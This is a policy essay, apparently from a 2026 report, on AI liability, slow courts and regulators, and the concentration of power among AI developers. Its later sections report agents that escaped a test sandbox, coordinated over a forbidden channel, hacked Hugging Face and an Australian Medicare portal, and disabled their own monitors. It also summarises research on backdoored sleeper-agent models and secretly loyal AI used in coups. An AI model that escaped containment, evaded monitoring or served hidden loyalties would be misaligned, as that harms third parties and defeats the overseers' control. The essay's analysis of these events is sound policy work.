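In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of the results, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), summarizes the findings fairly well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models lag on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its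 staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Task length does not measure danger, so a model that can do tasks 500 times as long will not necessarily do 500 times as much damage. An agent could do a month's worth of work rewriting a payroll system without hurting anyone, while a short answer to someone making a virus could cause terrible harm. The figures show only that the models on sale when a court rules will probably be able to do things that the model in the lawsuit could not.

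### Why speed might prevent learning

If models change this much during a lawsuit, the judgment will concern a model that nobody uses any more. British engineers could test a complete Comet airliner in a water tank and learn about every other Comet in service. A court that spends three years on why an agent committed fraud may learn about a fault that has since disappeared, while nobody has looked for the new faults in the agent's successors.

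This is a serious objection to relying on the technical details of a case, but judgments often concern conduct more than technology. If a court holds that a developer was careless to give an untested agent access to customers' bank accounts, the ruling applies equally well to the next agent. The rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, that a whole industry can be careless, is still used even though the radios in the case are obsolete. Dickinson prefers slow, general law because it lasts in this way. Technical lessons also carry over when new models share the training methods of the old ones, though less reliably.

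Another danger is that companies release models faster than anyone can observe them. METR's ordinary test of a model takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check suspicious results by hand. Its measurements page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models METR had not yet measured.

Thorough reviews take longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, examined the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training two more models by November. METR's experts had access to private data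 and the company's cooperation, whereas a lawyer for an injured third party would have neither and would take far longer.

Nielsen makes the same point about society as a whole. AI may help people discover new dangers as fast as technology advances, but responding often requires joint action by many institutions that move no faster than before. He points out that the dangers we know about are those "discovered by a very slow-moving species". He admits that his comparison of the two speeds is a rough guide to intuition, not a model. The comparison is most persuasive for dangers that need a coordinated defence, such as a new virus, and less so for a fault that one company can repair on its own servers.

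### AI that helps to build AI

The delay would matter even more if AI sped up its own development. AI already helps researchers write code and run experiments. This may produce better models sooner, and those models may then help more. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system would design its successor without human help.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining private data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the estimate was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

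Doubling the pace of AI progress squares the growth that occurs during a lawsuit. If task length doubles every three and a half months instead of every seven, a three-year case spans about ten doublings instead of five, and the growth before judgment rises from about 35-fold to about 1,250-fold.

*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called this number very uncertain. It saw no evidence of an obstacle that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. It gave almost no weight to employees' informal estimates that AI let them work up to twelve times as fast, because a person can work faster without the whole company doing so.

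Readers outside Anthropic cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove private information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. The comparison is also open to question because the index covers tasks that are easy to mark, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog's summary of the assessment, adds that the figure falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers.

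Some readers were alarmed, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement was less than a year away, although he allowed that the estimates might be wrong or that progress might meet an obstacle. He also drew attention to models that companies use privately before they release anything comparable. Outsiders cannot learn from the faults of these models while they remain private.

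The evidence does not show that the feedback is self-sustaining, meaning that AI's own contributions would keep the acceleration going without more people and money. Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could rise further by default.

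OpenAI has published more detail about its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish a research task without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate also varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. On this evidence, OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon (the task length at which they succeed half the time) of only a few hours on real research, far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for a model from the spring on test tasks.

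The technology writer Ramez Naam makes the most detailed sceptical case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. If so, the pace depends on investors continuing to pay.

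How much an agent's time horizon grows during a lawsuit depends on its doubling time. A horizon that starts at 16 minutes can double as often as one that starts at nine hours, so the gap Naam describes between tests and real work does not by itself help the courts keep pace. His more relevant claim is that the 80% horizon at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends predicted. Four months at one company is limited evidence, but it is a reason to doubt the 500-fold figure as a forecast for real work.

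### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption, and argues that the speed of invention is the wrong thing to measure. A hospital that buys an AI system has to test it, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. This usually takes longer when the use is more dangerous. The paper compares AI with electricity, which took about forty years to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign their buildings and methods of work. It also cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of their working hours.

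If they are right, courts have more time than the table suggests, because most harm would come from AI in use, and people would put it to serious use over decades. Kapoor has not changed his mind about open-ended work. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, he welcomed METR's more creative tests, was not surprised that models did badly on them, and said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

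Slow adoption protects people best from harms that require wide use, such as a bad diagnostic system spreading through a country's hospitals. It protects them less from harms that a single user can cause. A criminal can use a new tool without retraining any staff, and OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. AI companies also adopt their own tools very quickly. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. The work that could speed up AI most is therefore among the least likely to be delayed by slow institutions.

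### Liability that acts before the judgment

In the economic model of liability, a company acts long before it loses a lawsuit, whereas the calculation with the three-year lawsuit assumes that it does nothing until then. The battery firm hires its watchman before the first test, and whether the court will take three months or three years makes little difference to that decision. If the firm expects to pay $100 million in three years and could earn 10% a year on its money until then, that is equivalent to paying about $75 million today. The delay therefore weakens its incentive by a quarter, and a court can restore the full incentive by adding interest.

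Gil Friedman considers liability a partial solution to the pacing problem. It leaves the choice of precautions to companies, which can act at once. A regulation that required safety audits only for models above a certain size might soon miss smaller models with the same dangerous abilities. But a company liable for harm from those smaller models would still have a reason to test them.

This reply is largely right about incentives, but it doesn't solve the problem of learning. A company can prepare only for harms it can imagine, and it estimates the chance of harm from its experience with earlier models. The faster models improve, the less useful that experience is. Companies can also misread their own tests, as De Havilland did. Managers also need some idea of how a court will treat them. If judges have not yet decided who pays when a sales agent defames a competitor, the company knows only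 that it might owe something.

Rapid AI progress therefore weakens liability least when the danger is familiar and the law is clear, as when an AI agent commits an ordinary fraud. Liability is weakened most when only an accident could reveal the danger, because several more capable models may be in use by the time anyone understands what happened.

### Faster detection and defence

AI might also shorten the delays. METR already uses language models to search its records for signs of cheating, though people still check the results. In a contest that DARPA, the American military's research agency, finished in 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. Similar tools could help a victim's expert search millions of records for the moment when an agent went wrong.

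These tools help most by shortening the time it takes to discover a harm and its cause. They help much less in court, where delays come from hearings, negotiations and appeals, which exist partly so that each side can answer the other. They also don't ensure that anyone acts on what they find. A repaired program protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. Attackers can use the same tools to look for flaws, and they need only one that nobody has repaired.

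A company can shift its attention quickly after a shock. OpenAI reports that the working time its researchers devoted to safety and alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, rose by 77% between January and September 2026. The growth picked up significantly after the company responded to the Hugging Face break-in. No court had ruled on the matter, so the company was reacting to embarrassment and fear of something worse, and perhaps also to expected liability. However, more time spent on safety does not show that the next models were safer.

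### The same clock for regulators

The European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious law on AI so far, shows how long regulation can take:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
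| August 2026 | Original date for most duties on high-risk systems |
| December 2027 | New date for those duties |
| August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI in products such as toys and lifts |

The National Law Review reported that the postponement became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The first of the new dates falls more than six and a half years after the proposal. Even at the slower pace of doubling every seven months, the length of task AI can do would double eleven times in that period, growing more than 2,000-fold. The original proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The Commission proposed the EU's revised product liability rules a year and a half after the AI Act, but they will apply a year before most of the high-risk duties.

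Marchant's answer is soft law, meaning standards, codes of conduct and similar commitments that a government does not directly enforce. A professional body can revise a standard without waiting for a legislature. Marchant admits in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* that soft law "may be the worst form of governance, except for all the others". One weakness is that an organization can drop a commitment as quickly as it can revise one, as Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause shows.

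A rule can be slow to write and still act before harm occurs. The American drug safety law was more than twenty years old when Frances Kelsey used it against thalidomide. Under such a law, a slow official delays the product rather than letting harm continue as a slow court would, which is an advantage when an error could be catastrophic. But the official must be able to recognise the danger, and METR's difficulties suggest this will be hard even for specialists.

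Slow courts therefore count against liability only if some other rule would work faster or act earlier. A new statute often won't do either, at least for its first several years. An existing power to stop a release acts earlier, provided that the agency can test a model well enough to know when to use it. Even that power may come too late if companies use their most capable models privately for months, because requiring a licence to sell a model does nothing about harm the model causes before it goes on sale.

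## What if a developer becomes too powerful to hold to account?

Liability depends on a court being able to make the defendant pay. If a company refuses, officers of the court can seize its money and property. Even the richest American companies have accepted this power. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break up Standard Oil, which refined most of the country's oil, and the company split into 34 parts.

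Two other checks work before anyone goes to court. Customers who distrust a company can go to a rival, and employees can refuse to do something dangerous or tell outsiders about it. Critics of permissionless experimentation fear that AI could weaken all three checks at once. Some of what they describe is already happening, but much of it is conjecture.

### Changing the law

A company doesn't need to defy a court if the legislature has already removed the victim's right to sue. One recent attempt to do this was Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI backed in April 2026 while it was before the state senate (PPC Land, 2026). The bill would protect frontier developers from lawsuits over "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, property damage of at least $1 billion, and a criminal's use of AI to develop a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon (Quartz,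 2026). The developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports, and would lose the protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

A developer that was merely careless would therefore owe damages for an accident that killed 99 people but nothing for one that killed 100. The American nuclear scheme also limits liability, but it first collects up to about $16 billion for victims. A limit can therefore still provide for victims even if, as supporters could argue, no company can pay for the very worst disasters. In July Governor JB Pritzker signed a law with a similar name, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It requires large developers to report risks from their models, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

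The other route is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. This matters for liability because American tort law is mostly state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), from the same outlet, describe the main attempts:

| Date | Attempt | Result by the end of November 2026 |
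|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | Colorado weakened its AI law before any court had ruled on suits from the department and from Elon Musk's company xAI |
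| March 2026 | A White House framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Congress had not enacted it |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill barring new state duties on developers over risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | One of its two authors proposed letting stricter state laws stand |

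In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier draft by the FRONTIER Act's authors. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze that month. Reports in September described a Senate draft that paired preemption with new federal powers. That draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

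The companies and their allies have tried repeatedly to obtain a federal statute but have not yet succeeded. Most of these proposals target laws written specifically for AI. The FRONTIER Act expressly preserves generally applicable law, so people should still be able to bring ordinary negligence suits. Weil would still regard a broad ban on state AI laws as a serious loss because it would stop states from closing gaps in tort law, and he thinks Congress's record on technology gives no reason to expect a federal replacement.

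Lobbying has been more successful at stopping individual state bills. A Utah bill would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then told the state senate's majority leader it considered the bill "unfixable", and that the bill died in the senate. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce it.

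Voters seem to be the main obstacle to immunity at present. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll at that month's elections said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that one House Democrat has drafted a bill to make suing AI developers easier. These two years are weak evidence that much richer companies will eventually get their way, though the fear is reasonable.

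### When the government needs the company

A government may hesitate to punish a supplier it cannot replace. In June 2025 Elon Musk threatened, during a quarrel with President Trump, to retire the SpaceX capsule that NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the space station. He withdrew the threat within hours, but NASA had no comparable American alternative ready.

Nvidia, whose chips most frontier developers use, is a more recent and more ambiguous case. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 during a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage. Five days later, the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but by 23 November it had reinstated him after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating one of Nvidia's customers for smuggling, until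 Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

This may be a government protecting a company it needs, or a president showing a company's directors who is in charge. Either way, the relationship is too close for anyone to rely on the executive branch as a neutral enforcer. But members of Congress from both parties quickly pushed for tighter export controls, and Huang was due to testify in December.

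The Pentagon so far depends less on any one AI developer. In July 2025 it gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it had at least four suppliers to choose from. It would become more dependent if one of them pulled far ahead of the others, or if officials built so much of their work around one model that switching to another would take years.

### What only the company knows

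A court can order a company to hand over documents, but the plaintiff's lawyers need some idea of what to ask for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model as a customer would, failed.

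This experiment is small, but it suggests that outsiders can discover a good deal if they have access. The developer's advantage comes largely from controlling that access, which courts and legislatures can force it to share. The rewritten FRONTIER Act, for example, would require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Exclusive knowledge is a more serious problem when nobody outside the developer knows a model exists, because no one will ask a court for access to it.

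### When AI replaces the staff

A company's leaders can't do much without the cooperation of its employees. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* is a recent example of AI staff speaking out. Such a letter has no legal force, but managers take notice because the signatories are hard to replace and because the public tends to believe people who have worked on the technology.

Employees showed this power most clearly in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned, and Altman was back within five days. Staff can evidently overrule the people who formally control an AI company, but they may use that power to resist oversight as well as to support it.

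If AI systems did most of the research, far fewer people could refuse. Fewer people may also need to know a company's secrets as automation advances, which would make leaks less likely. OpenAI still needs its researchers, because its agents can't finish most of the longer research tasks without help. Nobody has yet shown that automation has weakened staff's influence at a frontier developer.

### AI-enabled coups

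Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took this argument furthest in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Seizing a country has always required many helpers. Soldiers must obey, officials must keep working, and enough of them have sometimes refused to make a coup fail. The paper argues that AI more capable than people could remove the need for these helpers, so that a very small group, or even one person, might seize power in an established democracy. It describes three ways this could become possible:

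- **Open loyalty.** A head of government or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains models to serve him while appearing to serve their users. The army buys the models, they pass its tests, and they later turn on the government.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people inside a company or government have sole use of AI that is far better than any human at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons.

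These could reinforce one another. For instance, a chief executive with exclusive access to the best hacking model might use it to plant secret loyalties in other people's systems.

There is experimental evidence for a simple form of secret loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and code with deliberate weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, the researchers knew what behaviour they had trained into the models, and a rule about dates is much simpler than a plan to help a particular person take over a country.

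Favouritism can also arise by accident. Because users could see Grok 4's searches, they noticed in July 2025 that xAI's model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had done this to align its answers with the company's views, and changed the model's instructions.

The rest of the argument is conjecture. No AI system can replace an army, and nobody knows whether one developer could stay far enough ahead of everyone else for long enough. But the motive needs little proof. Nielsen (2025) observes in *ASI existential risk* that few people want to destroy the world, but a great many want to dominate others.

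Liability would do very little to deter someone planning a coup, who expects either to control the courts afterward or to go to prison. It might still make the company's other shareholders and its insurers more watchful, since they could lose everything if the coup failed.

### Losing power without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. The paper argues that economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions can't function without human work. Companies need people as workers and customers, and governments need their taxes. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

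Suppose AI then becomes better and cheaper at nearly all of this work. Any company that keeps people in charge loses business to companies that don't. Workers earn less, so companies have less reason to make what workers want. A state that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI companies use their money to influence law and culture, and the new laws help them make more. People might remain comfortable for a long time while their share of economic power shrank, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems could use more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping this process.

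It is well established that labour's share has held steady for a century and that companies are under pressure to automate. But the steady share also counts against the prediction, because many earlier machines did not reduce it much. The paper replies that those machines took over particular tasks and left people free to move to others, whereas AI may compete with people at almost every kind of mental work. The prediction depends on whether it will, and no existing evidence settles that. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

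Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test of the claim about taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy, which fits the claim. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found no such effect in 2011. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. The danger may therefore be smaller in countries where citizens already have strong institutions, though even Norway still needs its people to work.

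If the paper is right, liability can't help, because there is nobody to sue. Replacing a clerk with software isn't a tort, and neither is buying from a cheaper supplier. Safety licensing wouldn't address the problem either, since every model involved might be safe to use.

### Is power concentrating now?

Much of the financial evidence suggests that power is concentrating in a few large companies. In August 2026 Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion. In September Axios reported that OpenAI's was near $70 billion, though OpenAI did not confirm the figure. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Very few newcomers could raise enough money to compete directly with these companies.

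In *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, Komaitis (2026) argues that AI is the opposite of the early internet. Anyone could publish on the internet or switch services, because no company owned the underlying protocols. The most powerful AI models, by contrast, depend on private data and expensive chips, and the companies that own them also run much of the world's cloud computing, search and social media. He puts the chance that AI will on balance help democracy at "effectively zero", which is far more confident than his argument supports. He accepts that open models and models people run on their own machines can give users more control.

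The rankings look much more competitive. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index with 53 points on 7 September 2026. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Xiaomi claimed 46 for a model with open weights, ahead of two other open models from Chinese companies. A customer who distrusts the leading developer can therefore get something nearly as good elsewhere. A business that can run an open model need not depend on any developer.

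These rankings leave out models that companies use only internally, so the true gap may be wider. A lead of a few months also becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every seven months, a company three months ahead has a model that can do tasks 1.3 times as long as its rival's. If it doubled every month, the same company's model could do tasks eight times as long. A developer whose AI greatly accelerated its own research might get far ahead of its rivals within a year, although current evidence doesn't show this is happening.

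### The classical-liberal reply

Defenders of permissionless experimentation have long worried about concentrated power, and they think licensing would make it worse. A $5 million licence would take half the annual revenue of a start-up earning $10 million, but less than 0.01% of OpenAI's. In May 2023 Altman urged the Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models. He wanted to spare smaller developers, but a start-up that succeeds will eventually cross whatever threshold the law sets. At a December 2026 panel, Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA warned that even inconsistent state rules could push smaller services out of some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

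Competition has also weakened companies that seemed too dominant to challenge. The American government sued IBM in 1969 for monopolising the computer industry and dropped the case in 1982. By then, smaller machines from other companies were transforming the market. On this view, the best protection against a powerful developer is to let others build better models without needing permission from officials who are friendly with that developer.

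The strongest part of the reply is that a government has money and clever software, as an AI company does, but also police, prisons and an army. An agency that decides who may build powerful AI can reward loyal companies, ruin critical ones and keep the best systems for the government's own use. *AI-Enabled Coups* treats heads of government as potential plotters too. If a president wanted exclusive access to the most capable models, a licensing agency under his control would help him get it. The White House's dealings with Nvidia's board give little reason to think it would let such an agency work independently.

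Weil adds that licensing gives a company little reason to keep improving safety once it is approved. A company might also use official approval to persuade a jury that it had been careful, so licensing could weaken liability as well as competition.

Compact argues that classical liberals oppose intervention partly because it may lead to tyranny, but that leaving the AI industry alone might produce tyranny too. Many people in the industry believe they are building what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Dean Ball replied that he doesn't consider a singleton likely, and compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which did a great deal to people without their consent and still turned out for the better. The comparison is fair, but factories needed workers, who could strike and demand the vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* disputes whether AI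 will need workers.

### Buterin's decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offers a more constructive version of the reply. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, an approach he called "d/acc", for defensive, decentralised or democratic acceleration. His examples include cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against pandemics, more secure software, and Community Notes, a system in which users with differing views jointly correct misleading posts. He argued that Switzerland's mountains made it hard to conquer and helped it govern itself without a strong central ruler. If ordinary people could protect themselves cheaply, they would need a powerful company or state less.

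Decentralisation also gives more people dangerous abilities. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus. Buterin's plan works only if the defences are ready first, and some may not be, since it is often easier to release a virus than to vaccinate a population. Many defences are also public goods that no company will make much money from.

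In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggested supplementing defence with liability. Users of AI would be liable for harm, and so would the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, so that everyone has a reason to secure their computers. If that seemed too weak, he would accept a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their operation every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so those bodies could not use it to favour one company or country.

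### Does the reply defend permissionless experimentation?

Much of the reply applies only to licensing. Someone could agree that a licensing agency would protect OpenAI and tempt presidents, and still want Congress to refuse immunity, protect whistleblowers and buy AI from several suppliers. Davidson and his colleagues recommend using several suppliers, auditing for secret loyalties and sharing the best models more widely. None of these measures requires a start-up to ask permission before training a model.

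The reply does directly support permissionless experimentation where competition from newcomers keeps a powerful developer in check. Open models give customers an alternative to that developer, and a rule that made the developers of open models wait for approval could take it away. The September rankings suggest that this check still works, at least for models the public can use.

Permissionless experimentation with liability after harm would give much less protection against a developer whose private models were improving faster than anyone else could follow. The freedom to compete does little good if newcomers can't catch up, and customers can't leave a model that the company uses only internally. The case for letting that developer continue without outside inspection would then depend on trusting the people who run it, and classical liberals have long warned against trusting government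 officials in that way.

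## How has liability worked in AI cases so far?

Debates about AI and liability have mostly relied on older technologies and invented examples, but since 2024 courts have received real cases. Most concern chatbots that allegedly harmed vulnerable users. The first cases about AI agents that broke into other people's computers arrived in 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders got into the servers of Hugging Face, the AI hosting company. The company noticed and disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities in a supposedly sealed environment, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and the agents had found a way onto the internet.

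OpenAI and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published reports on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a channel they were not supposed to have, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

The feedback in this case was far better than it was for asbestos or leaded petrol. The victim noticed within days, the responsible company came forward about a week after the attack, and it could easily afford to pay. OpenAI also had its agents' records to examine.

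Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by 26 May. According to the complaint, OpenAI took the affected software offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face began within the week. If the allegation is right, OpenAI resumed too early despite the warning, as the airline did with Comet flights after the crash off Elba.

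### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to build better defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, as Constantin reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). $100 million is about half a day of OpenAI's revenue, based on the figure Axios reported in September.

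A Russian report on Delangue's interview with CNN, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), gives his reasons for staying out of court. He called the attack a crime and wanted existing law to hold companies responsible for such mistakes. But he had about 200 employees and lacked the resources and desire to fight a giant AI developer for years. He also thought the field needed cooperation more than conflict. In September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it has little reason to start a quarrel with one of them.

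Few plaintiffs would have an easier case, because California law lets the owner of a hacked computer claim compensation and the defendant had published an account of what its agents did. If this victim would not sue, smaller ones with weaker evidence probably won't either. The decision not to sue also matters for Weil's proposal to award punitive damages for near misses, because a court can add them only to a claim that somebody has brought.

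Private bargaining can still do some good. Delangue asked for something that would have helped everyone who relies on shared software, which most injured companies would not do. But he was free to accept less, and people who might suffer from the next escape had no say in the bargaining.

### The pauses

OpenAI changed its training plans without waiting for a lawsuit. On 18 August it said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

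On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a block on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a broader pause after cases involving American government websites became public. The company also held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. In early October it disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to switch off the software that monitored them.

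After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched its own records. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, beginning in April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks. One company had learned from another's accident within days, but the first break-in had gone unreported for about three months and might have remained so if OpenAI had not come forward.

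### A breach the victim did not notice

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an online portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny reports that Australia found out from an email. The breach was public by 28 September, when Florida's attorney general cited it in court, so up to three months passed before outsiders could react.

The delay included the time OpenAI took to discover what its agent had done and the time it then took to tell the victim. OpenAI probably made the discovery only because it was reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face incident. If the agent had copied patients' records, those patients could not have sued in July, because neither they nor their government knew that anything had happened.

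The company that caused the harm controlled both parts of the delay, and fear of liability can discourage a company from looking for problems, as Ball warned, or from reporting them promptly. To its credit, OpenAI did look and did tell the Australians, but its disclosures have since supplied much of the evidence against it. The private lawsuit draws heavily on OpenAI's report, and California's later suit relies on more than 80 incidents that OpenAI reported to the state.

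### A stranger goes to court

On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST had not been hacked. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that somebody should sue once it was clear that Hugging Face would not. The case depends on three California laws:

- The Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, section 502 of the Penal Code, forbids anyone knowingly to enter a computer system without permission, or to cause someone else to. Only the owner of the computer or data can claim compensation under it, which rules out LASST.
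- The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff sue over business practices that are unfair or that break another law. LASST uses it to bring the anti-hacking law into the case. A private plaintiff can win an injunction or get its own money back, but cannot win damages.
- Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

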